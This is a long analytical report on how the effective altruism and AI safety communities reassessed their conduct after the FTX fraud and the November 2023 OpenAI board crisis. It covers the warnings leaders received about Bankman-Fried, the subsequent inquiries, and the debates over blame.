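# How the AI safety community reassessed its past after the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis

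## What happened at FTX and OpenAI, and whom did it shake?

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken billions of dollars of his customers' money. A year later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days. Both events affected the fairly small community of people who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Bankman-Fried had been one of the community's largest donors, and two of the four directors who dismissed Altman had ties to the movement that many people in the community came from. After each event, members wrote at great length about what they had got wrong. These retrospectives reinterpret the community's past conduct in light of what happened later.

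### Three communities and two forums

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Many early adherents gave to cheap, well-tested health charities. Others argued that lowering the risk of a global catastrophe would do more good. EA groups were among the first to fund research into the long-term consequences of AI, well before most people had heard of large language models, according to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer.

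The rationalist community is an overlapping network around the website LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It has focused on clear thinking and, from early on, the risks of AI. The AI safety community is the people and organisations working to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them came from the other two groups, though by 2023 the field also included academics and company researchers with no tie to either.

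Nobody keeps membership lists for the three communities, so any percentage for their overlap would be a guess, but their shared funders give a better idea of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, belongs to both the rationalist and AI safety communities. By far its largest funder had been Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the biggest EA grantmaker, which spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had accepted a grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Commenters mentioned both funding ties under the resignation letter from Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues, who ran that foundation's main grant programme. One donor's fall could therefore hurt an EA charity, a rationalist website and an AI safety institute at the same time.

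These people argue in public, chiefly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which run on the same software. Anyone may register and write, and readers vote posts and comments up or down, which gives each a score called karma. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more than newcomers' votes, so the score leans towards the judgement of regulars. High karma shows that a post pleased the people who voted on it, but it doesn't show whether they agreed with it or whether anyone will act on it. Readers also vote for a post because they find it brave, useful or well written, and comments carry a separate score for agreement. Karma doesn't reflect the views of people who have left the movement in disgust, because they no longer vote.

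### FTX: the donor and the fraud

Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist and the movement's best-known example of "earning to give", which means seeking a high income in order to donate it. Platformer describes him as trying to get rich as fast as possible so that he could start giving the money away. In 2017 he founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and hired other effective altruists. A group of them left in 2018 after a quarrel over how he ran the firm. He founded FTX in 2019.

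The FTX Future Fund, his foundation's programme for improving humanity's long-term prospects, opened in February 2022. Its launch announcement, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), promised at least $100 million in grants that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI and protection against biological catastrophe. According to *EA updates for April 2022* (2022), $100 million a year would put the fund at a similar level to Open Philanthropy, which had until then been the single dominant funder. The fund made around $100 million in grants before it shut, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page. The page lists its staff as Nick Beckstead, who was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill. MacAskill,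 a philosopher, had helped to found effective altruism and was its most prominent spokesman.

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and on 8 November the exchange stopped paying them out. The entire Future Fund team resigned on 10 November, which Reynolds reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). In their letter Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the businesses behind the money, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. They condemned deception by FTX's leaders "to the extent that" it had occurred, which they did not yet know because they were following the news online like everybody else. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried resigned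 the same day.

In November 2023 a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He had told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from its own assets. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, he had also directed colleagues to alter the exchange's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts, and he used the deposits to repay Alameda's lenders, buy real estate, invest and give to politicians of both parties. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, figures that the Associated Press repeated in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam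 Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026).

Bankman-Fried's conviction survived an appeal in June 2026, and he then asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. He complains that the trial judge kept him from showing that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, who have since been repaid with interest. This argument failed on appeal because, as The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to cause the victim a net economic loss. The court has not yet decided whether to hear his case. Even if he won, the ruling would concern which evidence a jury may see, and would hardly restore the view his grantees had of him in the summer of 2022.

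### OpenAI: five days in November 2023

The second crisis began about two weeks after the guilty verdict. OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought no single for-profit company should control the technology they hoped to build. Four years later they needed far more money than donors would give, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and sold stakes in it to investors. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Its duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across all subjects, would benefit everyone, and the company's charter put that duty before shareholders' interests.

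By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had shrunk to six people, three of them employees. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had left in March, and Platformer observed that his departure made the board less business-oriented.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the dismissal | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | Chief executive again; back on the board in March 2024 |
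| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Lost the chair, then quit as president | President again, without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it, then regretted it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University, formerly at Open Philanthropy | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Entrepreneur, also a trustee of Effective Ventures UK | Voted for it | Left the board |
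| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for it | Stayed |

Effective Ventures was the pair of charities, one British and one American, that legally housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several sister organisations.

On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company temporarily. The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Brockman quit within hours, and by the evening three more people were leaving, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

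On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision to remove Altman had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security, and called it a breakdown in communication. On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Shear wrote that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, but he did not give their reason. Many onlookers thought these statements all but cleared Altman.

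Pressure from staff decided the outcome on Monday. By mid-afternoon more than 95 percent of the 700-odd employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman came back, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered the two men their own research division, which the others might join. Sutskever apologised for his part and joined the call for their return. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Late on Tuesday 21 November (already the 22nd in much of the world), OpenAI and Altman agreed on his return. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman to stay on the board, and no one with known EA ties remained.

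### Why members felt implicated

FTX's collapse shook people most directly through money. Some grantees had planned their next years around Future Fund grants. They lost the remaining instalments and didn't know whether the bankrupt estate would let them keep what they had already spent. But the unease went well beyond the grantees, because the movement had held Bankman-Fried up as proof that earning to give worked, and its best-known philosopher had signed the resignation letter as a member of his staff.

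Bankman-Fried's ideas also sounded familiar to members. In the comments under the letter, they shared old interviews in which he had taken utilitarian reasoning further than most people would, and one member asked whether he might have been a decent man without it. A former Alameda colleague didn't think so, saying Bankman-Fried had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, but added that readers should give this impression hardly any weight. Another participant concluded that the community should move from "EA exceptionalism", the belief that its members are wiser or better than other people, towards self-doubt. Within days of the collapse, members had already raised much of what they would argue about for the next four years.

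EA's link to OpenAI was through two directors with EA backgrounds, who made up half of the remaining board. Someone pointed this out on the EA Forum at once, and much of Silicon Valley drew the same conclusion more bluntly. By Monday some forum members were calling the affair a second Bankman-Fried. Others answered that Sutskever, who was not an effective altruist, had probably started it, and that directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its mission regardless of the share price. Later evidence supports the first point. In May 2026 Toner testified that the process had begun when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Describing the dismissal as an EA plot leaves out both Sutskever, who started it, and D'Angelo.

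Yet community members had reason to feel implicated in the board crisis regardless of who started it. Many had put their hopes, and some their careers, into an inside strategy of seeking safety through influence within AI companies rather than pressure from outside. They pursued that influence through jobs, board seats, grants and friendly relations. The OpenAI board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive of the leading AI company was about the strongest tool the strategy could have, and the directors lost it after using it once. While the outcome was still open, Platformer wrote that the episode had made AI safety people "look like laughingstocks".

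The two events therefore raised different questions. At FTX, the crime was committed by a donor, Bankman-Fried, over whom no EA body had any authority. EA leaders could have refused his money, checked his accounts or warned others, and people have argued about what those leaders knew and whether their ideas had encouraged him. At OpenAI, the directors used a power they legally held, and the staff and investors defeated them by threatening to leave. The argument there is about competence and strategy, and members of the community disagreed even about which side had behaved badly.

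A criminal trial and an appeal settled the main facts about FTX, but no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's board was right to dismiss Altman. A jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but Musk had accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Altman's dismissal came up only as evidence about his character.

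### How to tell whether a new reading of the past lasted

Members of the AI safety community announced many lessons after both events, but announcing a lesson takes little effort. This report gives each lesson one of three verdicts, based on what became of it. A new reading of the past *took hold* if people acted on it, or if later writers assume it without arguing for it. The best evidence is action that requires giving something up, such as a charity writing stricter rules for accepting gifts, a funder moving its money, or a researcher turning down a job. Even then the motive needs checking, because a charity may have tightened its rules only because a regulator or an insurer told it to.

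A reading is *contested* if informed people still argue over it. The evidence is recent writing on both sides, preferably by people who know the other side's facts. A furious thread from November 2022 shows only that the question was open then. A reading was *dropped* if community members demanded something and later neither acted on the demand nor argued for it.

A small proposal from the thread under the Future Fund letter shows how the tests work. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had explained there why he took FTX money although he distrusted Bankman-Fried. Another commenter suggested a norm that grantees with doubts about a donor should state them publicly when they accept the money, so that nobody mistakes acceptance for an endorsement. The approving replies in 2022 are weak evidence that the idea took hold. It did if grantees now publish such statements. If they don't, but writers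 on the forums still press them to, the idea is contested. If neither happens, members dropped it.

The written record is skewed and incomplete, and reading more of it cannot fix that. People with time, confidence and a taste for argument write more on forums than people with a job at an AI company to protect, and those who quit the movement seldom come back to explain why. For a long time, the leaders who knew most about FTX were under legal advice not to speak about it, so the early debate went on largely without them.

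Silence is especially hard to interpret. When former Alameda staff did not come forward in 2022, some outsiders assumed that they had signed agreements not to criticise the firm. Several replied that their agreements contained no such clause, and one had refused to sign because of a clause that may never have been there. Habryka reported that nearly everyone who had warned him about Bankman-Fried seemed afraid of retaliation, and others kept quiet for reasons they preferred not to give. All of these people had something to say. Many observers made a similar mistake about OpenAI's board, assuming that it had no evidence because it produced none during the five days. According to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence before the dismissal, and he confirmed that he had sent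 the board a memo about Altman.

For this reason, "dropped" is the least certain of the three verdicts. Silence on a forum is not enough to show that a demand was dropped. There must also be other evidence, such as a promised inquiry whose date has passed, or a former advocate who returns to the subject without repeating the demand.

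## What did community leaders know about Bankman-Fried, and who investigated?

Four and a half years before FTX failed, about half the staff of Bankman-Fried's first company quit, and several of them told people in the effective altruism (EA) movement that he was dishonest. Some of those they told later ran or advised his foundation. Critics make three charges based on this history, often without distinguishing them: that EA leaders had evidence of fraud, that they had evidence of bad character, and that they promoted him anyway. The first charge is weak, the second is strong against at least a few named people, and the third is largely a matter of public record.

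### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried started Alameda in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on interviews with seven people and documents from the period. The founders meant to give away half the profits, and EA donors provided the initial money. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

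Alameda was in trouble within months. It had one good early trade, which exploited a price gap between Japan and other markets. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at the firm, recalled in the comments under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues that the trade earned between $10 million and $30 million, and that bad trades and mismanagement had lost nearly all of it by the time she left. She told TIME that the firm didn't know how much money it had, because it kept no clear record of its trades while Bankman-Fried pushed for more of them. Other former colleagues said he had registered himself as the sole owner after agreeing to hold 40 percent.

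In early April 2018, four executives summoned Bankman-Fried to a conference room in Berkeley. In a planning document that TIME reviewed, they had accused him of gross negligence, "misreporting numbers", failing to tell investors about poor results, and knowingly breaking agreements, particularly with creditors. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. The executives offered to buy him out if he resigned and threatened to quit if he didn't. He sat in silence, left the room, and refused the next day. The rest of the management team then resigned, along with roughly half of the 30 employees. One person who resigned later wrote on the EA Forum that Bankman-Fried's sole legal ownership had made his bargaining position far stronger than it should have been.

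The planning document is good evidence of what the executives believed at the time, but it presents one side's case in a fight over control of the company, and not everyone who left would have endorsed it. Ben West, who had quit a company he founded to join Alameda and stayed about three months, disputed parts of the story in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023). He had no affection for Bankman-Fried, who he recalled never prepared for any of their meetings, and he thought the firm would have made more money by buying and holding bitcoin. But when he left, Alameda paid him in cash for a shareholding that nobody had yet put in writing, which he considered more than fair. He agreed that the accounting was bad, but was over 80 percent confident that the truth about the broken ownership agreement was more complicated than TIME implied.

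People also disputed whether non-disparagement agreements with the firm had kept the departed staff quiet. Kerry Vaughan, a former CEA manager who spread the story of the split on Twitter in November 2022, believed they had. His source was the ex-employee who had refused to sign. Someone who had helped negotiate the severance terms commented under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues that they were fairly confident nobody's agreement contained such a clause. West's agreement did not, and Bankman-Fried had let him tell job candidates why they shouldn't join.

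So the clause probably bound nobody, which leaves more ordinary reasons for the silence. An early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement, and his friendship with MacAskill, discouraged people who hoped to work for EA organisations from speaking out. Another person recalled Bankman-Fried threatening to destroy them and boasting that EA leaders would believe him over them. West's experience was clearly different, but he had been an employee only briefly, and Bankman-Fried had little reason to fear him.

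### Who heard the warnings

Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy before the confrontation and in the months after it, according to four people who knew of the conversations. MacAskill heard from at least three people in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay reportedly raised Bankman-Fried's honesty, his taking of the whole company, and his relationships with subordinates. TIME also read emails from late 2018 in which senior figures discussed whether Bankman-Fried should remain on CEA's board. One of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019, and CEA did not answer TIME's questions about why. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already appeared in November 2022.

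The emails were written at the time, but the conversations are known only from people's memories, which conflict. MacAskill gave his side in April 2024 in a forum post, *Personal reflections on FTX*, and in a long interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*

| Point in dispute | TIME's sources | MacAskill in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| His position on the split | He took Bankman-Fried's side | He took neither side, and was mostly in touch with those who left |
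| Relationships with subordinates | People told him repeatedly | He heard nothing at the time; in 2022 he learned that Bankman-Fried had dated one colleague |
| A phone call with Mac Aulay in late 2018 | He "basically threatened" her, in Bouscal's words | The call was heated but concerned another matter, and the other person doesn't think he meant to intimidate |
| Closeness to Bankman-Fried | They were old friends | They met alone perhaps half a dozen times and never socialised as friends |

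The story of the threat is weak evidence. Bouscal was waiting beside Mac Aulay in an airport during the call, so she was reporting her impression of it, and she is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay's. The two accounts of the relationships can't both be right, and no published document shows which one is. MacAskill's invitation to a dinner for his book in August 2022 named "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried" as the host. People write such things out of politeness, but the phrase fits poorly with his later description of the friendship.

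People outside this small group heard less detailed warnings. One commenter under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues had asked EA leaders in 2021 whether Bankman-Fried kept his agreements. He heard that the split had been bitter and that the people who left felt cheated, but nobody mentioned a broken agreement or poor financial controls, and he tentatively concluded that Bankman-Fried kept his word. Habryka asked around in overlapping circles, and nearly everyone told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people. Vaughan had at first accused EA leadership in general. After reading these replies, he conceded that fewer people had known the details than he had thought, though he remained confident that Beckstead and MacAskill had known them. The claim that "EA leaders knew" is therefore too broad, and if it is true at all, it is true only of specific people.

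### What the three charges rest on

The Alameda staff who left in April 2018 could not have seen Bankman-Fried take FTX customers' deposits, because FTX did not exist yet and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019. According to TIME, none of the people who warned EA leaders claims to have told them about a specific crime or to have foreseen anything on this scale. Bouscal remembers telling a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but says they probably, and reasonably, took it as hyperbole.

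In the comments on MacAskill's post, a forum regular named Jason made a narrower version of the charge. He argued that the planning document already described a different kind of fraud, against Alameda's own investors, since lying to investors about results is close to a definition of fraud. Someone pointed out in reply that another alleged sign, the pooling of all the firm's money, means little at a company that trades on its own account, but lying to investors would still be fraud, if it happened. However, nobody has shown that MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky read the document or heard the accusation about investors. If they heard only what Mac Aulay is said to have told them, they had reason to keep their distance from Bankman-Fried, but hardly enough to call the police.

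The evidence of Bankman-Fried's bad character is much stronger. It includes the 2018 emails, Habryka's recollections, and a message from a Slack channel for movement leaders, which the New Yorker published and Jason quoted. Before the collapse, its writer warned the leaders there that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles, that people closely associated him with EA, and that his reputation might get much worse.

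The leaders' best defence is that the evidence was out of date. By 2021 Alameda and FTX were worth billions, and MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that the former Alameda staff he knew had come to think either that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had grown up. One of them kept most of his life savings on FTX. An investor who had been caught up in the dispute wrote to congratulate Beckstead on his new job at the foundation. MacAskill is the only source for this, but if his account is accurate, some of the people who had raised the alarm no longer believed it. That would support the leaders' sincerity more than their judgement, because they were treating commercial success as evidence of honesty. One forum member had also assumed that big, well-funded companies seldom hide serious misconduct, but later checked this against records of start-ups and major philanthropists and found that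 it was false.

Community leaders clearly promoted Bankman-Fried. Beckstead ran his foundation, and MacAskill advised it, unpaid, from January 2022. That year, MacAskill said on a podcast that he was "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him, offering to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" The messages came out in a lawsuit, and TIME reprinted them. MacAskill explained in *Personal reflections on FTX* that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment, and that he himself wanted to stay in touch with Musk, who had pledged to give away at least half of a vast fortune. Those are sensible reasons for making an introduction, but they don't explain why MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried.

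Habryka messaged several people at the time to object that EA organisations were repeating profiles of Bankman-Fried that dwelt on his beanbag bed and Toyota Corolla, although he was living in one of the most expensive properties in the Bahamas. In the thread under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, Habryka wrote that warnings and praise could circulate at the same time because they came from different people. He heard the warnings in his own part of the movement, while the praise came mostly from 80,000 Hours, MacAskill and others on the British side. This probably explains a good deal, but it can't account for MacAskill and Beckstead, who had heard the warnings themselves, according to TIME.

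The obvious alternative explanation is that leaders discounted the warnings because of Bankman-Fried's money. The Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected with MacAskill, and a person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. That may well be right, but it is an inference about motive, and no document has come to light that shows a leader weighing the money against the warnings.

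### The two inquiries

Soon after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures (EV) commissioned an outside law firm, Mintz, to examine EV's relations with the company. MacAskill and Beckstead took no part in EV's decisions on the matter because both were EV trustees who also held positions at the FTX Foundation. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. In December, EV announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including trustees and project heads, had known of the criminal fraud.

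Hardly any serious critic had claimed that they did. The published finding clears EV of the first charge but does not address the other two. People close to the investigation describe its purpose differently. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's American charity in January 2023, said it had three aims: to prepare for lawsuits, to show the British regulator that EV was being active, and to learn whether anyone had behaved in a way that should disqualify them from influence. Rebecca Kagan, who sat on the American board, described the investigation as narrow and mainly about EV's legal exposure. Robinson's third aim would have required Mintz to look at the warnings about character. If it did, its conclusions remain private. EV has said that it will publish nothing more, because witnesses spoke in confidence and publication could forfeit legal privilege.

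The Charity Commission for England and Wales opened a statutory inquiry into EV's British charity. It said early on that it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees, and it published its report in 2024, well over a year later. By Robinson's account, the Commission found no major problems in practice, criticised some of the charity's processes, and noted that the charity's finance and legal teams had since become stronger. The inquiry was a real test, because the Commission had legal powers and no stake in the answer. But it examined whether the trustees had run the charity properly. It was not responsible for judging whether EA leaders should have vouched for a donor, and it had no jurisdiction over the American charity.

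### The demand for a public investigation

Kagan had resigned from the American board in 2023. Around the beginning of April 2024, she explained that she had left because she strongly disagreed with what the board and EA leaders had done before and after FTX's collapse. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and then shown no interest in reform or investigation. She asked for an external inquiry into the community's mistakes, with public results, and for clarity about who, if anyone, leads EA. She proposed that CEA host the work and did not intend to do it herself. Her statement carries weight because she had served on the board, but she gave no names or incidents. Several readers complained that vague accusations from an insider could hurt people who had made forgivable mistakes while protecting anyone who had behaved badly.

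Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also called for an investigation, and was astonished that a movement which spent hundreds of hours on contests for criticism of itself would not pay one investigator. People involved in EA's response told him privately that everyone had been short of time, that law firms were unsuited to the job, and that lawyers were telling possible witnesses to say nothing. They also said that old promises of confidentiality covered some of the important meetings, and that a court might order an investigator to hand over notes. A CEA employee added that the Charity Commission's inquiry was still running, and that a frank account of EA's failings might lead the regulator to take drastic action.

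That last reason stopped applying within months, but the decision did not change. In October 2024 Robinson, by then head of CEA as well, set out a fuller case against an inquiry. He argued that courts and journalists had already published a great deal, so new facts would have to come from people who held private information and had little to gain by sharing it. They would insist on anonymity, and a report that concealed its sources could not restore trust, which was the purpose of an inquiry. He thought sceptics wouldn't believe an investigator from within EA, and he doubted that an outsider would understand the community well enough to convince its members. He also objected to the expense, as Mintz's investigation and the related legal work had cost more than $750,000.

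A forum member also objected that rumours are a bad way to catch fraud. If a bank's executives relied on gossip, the member argued, the bank would need better controls, not a study of how the executives might have listened harder. Habryka replied that leaders were still relying on rumour as their main defence against bad actors, and that a careful study of how it had failed would be the best argument for building something else.

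In the comments on MacAskill's post, Denis, who had worked at a multinational for twenty years, advised the movement to present itself as Bankman-Fried's victim and stop admitting mistakes, because the public would take any admission as proof that he and EA were the same thing. Jason replied that outsiders wouldn't accept that account without evidence. He added that companies following the usual rules of crisis management first remove everyone close to the scandal, guilty or not. EA had declined to do that to MacAskill and Beckstead because it would have been unfair and wouldn't have revealed the truth. Jason argued that EA therefore couldn't also refuse an inquiry that would establish what happened.

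Robinson's argument is persuasive against a single grand investigation meant to restore everyone's confidence. It is less persuasive against a modest request that recurs in these threads, that each of the leaders concerned say what they heard in 2018, from whom, and what they did about it. They could do this without an investigator, but it would take some courage or good legal insurance. Alameda's bankruptcy estate had sued Beckstead, and the case against him ended only weeks before Kagan wrote. One commenter proposed that organisations promise not to sue for libel over statements about FTX. Another proposed that somebody guarantee to pay speakers' legal fees, which would also deter weak lawsuits because plaintiffs could no longer use those fees to frighten defendants.

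### MacAskill's account, and Habryka's charge against him

Of the three leaders, only MacAskill has answered at length. Days after the collapse, he wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) that he had thought it speculative to worry that people would misuse EA ideas to do harm, and that he "was probably wrong". He then went quiet for nearly a year and a half. His lawyers opposed any public comment. By March 2023 he was ready to publish a post anyway, but the Mintz investigation was under way. He recalls in *Personal reflections on FTX* that the firm told him the draft came close to making it consider resigning, because his words might influence other witnesses. The investigation thus kept its most important witness silent during the months when people were deciding what to think, and the community never got to read its findings.

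When MacAskill did speak, he talked at length about the signs he might have missed, and found few. In mid-2022 Bankman-Fried had cut his planned giving, though he still planned to give about $100 million over the next year. That September the writer Michael Lewis mentioned that FTX was raising money from Saudi investors. MacAskill found this odd enough that he asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no, and later pleaded guilty to his part in the fraud. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that, looking back, he thought success had corrupted Bankman-Fried and disagreement no longer swayed him, and that the Alameda split had foreshadowed what happened. But he didn't think there were clues he should have spotted, since Lewis had access to whatever he wanted and noticed nothing, and employees close to Bankman-Fried's inner circle kept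 large sums on the exchange.

Most of this is a better defense against the charge that he should have detected a crime than against the charge that he gave a glowing reference to someone whose colleagues had called him a liar.

Habryka thought he could explain the reference. He had worked at CEA two levels below MacAskill, and in 2023 he wrote that over eight years he had seen MacAskill trade the health of the community, and something like intellectual integrity, for popularity and prestige about a dozen times. Among other examples, he said that MacAskill had been CEA's chief executive in name for about half a year while touring with a book and meeting the rich and famous, and that he never joined in discussion with the rest of the community. Benjamin Todd, who had founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, agreed that there had been mistakes and that CEA had been a mess, but he rejected the motive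 Habryka described. Todd wrote that MacAskill often found publicity and leadership stressful and seemed to do them out of duty when he would rather have lived as an academic.

The two men disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka replied that most people who chase prestige do it because it seems useful, whether or not they enjoy it, and that he was judging MacAskill's conduct and did not claim to know whether he meant well. Someone who courts the powerful out of duty may still do it too much. The two later talked, and Habryka withdrew or softened several of his claims, including those about the half-year of book tours and MacAskill's absence from discussion. They agreed that people MacAskill had hired and supervised had probably lied to both of them. Habryka now thought that MacAskill had been taken advantage of at CEA more than he had taken advantage of others, but he held MacAskill largely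 responsible for hiring those people and kept his overall opinion. That opinion is a former subordinate's judgement of character, now supported by fewer examples. The examples he revised concern CEA and the forum, and they do not show why MacAskill trusted Bankman-Fried.

### Would acting on the warnings have changed the outcome?

Even if MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky had believed everything Mac Aulay told them in 2018, they had no authority over Alameda. Its executives came closest to having any, and they had already tried the strongest measure available, threatening to leave and take half the firm with them. Bankman-Fried, who owned the company, refused to give in, moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt it with a few allies. Professional investors later examined FTX with far better access than any charity had, and still put large sums into it. Their failure to detect the fraud counts for a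 little less because investors are no worse off losing money to fraud than to bad luck, and so have less reason to look hard for it. Even so, disapproval from three people in philanthropy seems unlikely to have saved FTX's customers.

A forum member offered the most hopeful account of what community leaders could have changed, but granted that it was unlikely. In the spring of 2018 Alameda looked like a failure, so refusing Bankman-Fried's money would have cost EA organisations almost nothing. If they had publicly refused it unless he accepted a competent finance chief and thorough audits, some of his lieutenants might have turned away from him, and FTX might later have lacked the idealistic recruits it relied on. Each step is possible, but the whole chain requires that leaders would have acted firmly on a quarrel at a small trading firm and that Bankman-Fried would have cared about their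 refusal.

Acting on the warnings could have greatly reduced the harm to the movement itself. If EV had declined Bankman-Fried's donations, it would have had no FTX money for the bankruptcy estate to reclaim. If MacAskill and Beckstead had stayed out of the foundation, or left EV's boards before joining it, EV would not have lost two trustees to conflicts of interest when it most needed leadership. Grantees might have kept reserves and waited for money to arrive before spending it if they had known how little some people trusted the donor. Bankman-Fried could still have called himself an effective altruist, and newspapers would still have printed it, but the leaders could have replied that they had broken with him years before.

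West draws a different lesson from the same facts, which is that a defence is fragile if it works only when somebody notices the signs and feels nearly certain about them. He allows that stronger warnings may yet come to light and that people could get better at reading them, but he would still prefer to check donors by default, whatever anyone has heard about them. Robinson, whose organisation later adopted stricter donor checks, doubted that such checks would have exposed FTX, because that would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

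## Was the fraud one man's crime or a product of the community's ideas?

Anyone who wanted to change what the movement teaches had to decide why Bankman-Fried stole, a question West and Robinson could leave open when they argued about checks on donors. By early 2023, members had offered four explanations. Some held that the fraud was one man's crime and revealed little about EA. Others blamed a taste for extreme risk combined with naive consequentialism, a readiness to break ordinary moral rules when a rough calculation favours it. James Fodor blamed weak governance, and Habryka blamed a culture of deference and loose honesty that extended well beyond FTX. More than one of these explanations may be true, since a dishonest man can take advantage of both a convenient philosophy and a badly run company, but they differ on how likely the next big donor is to do the same.

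### One man's crime

In *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe*, posted three days after the bankruptcy filing, the anonymous forum member burner (2022) objected to calls for EA to "go back to bed nets", meaning cheap health charities. Bankman-Fried committed financial crimes, burner argued, but wanting to earn a fortune and give it away is not a crime, and neither is longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. On this argument, his conduct is no reason to abandon either.

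The logic is sound, but it concerns whether those ideas are right. Many critics were asking whether teaching them to ambitious students makes a few of the students more likely to steal, which even correct ideas could do. *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, a parody, mocked the blaming of ideas by holding the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik responsible. Novik tells readers in her books to do the right thing, and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had presumably thought she was doing it. The parody is a good reply to anyone who treats influence as guilt, but a weaker defence of EA, because Novik never gave Bankman-Fried career advice. MacAskill did, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and the movement later took Bankman-Fried's money and promoted him as an example.

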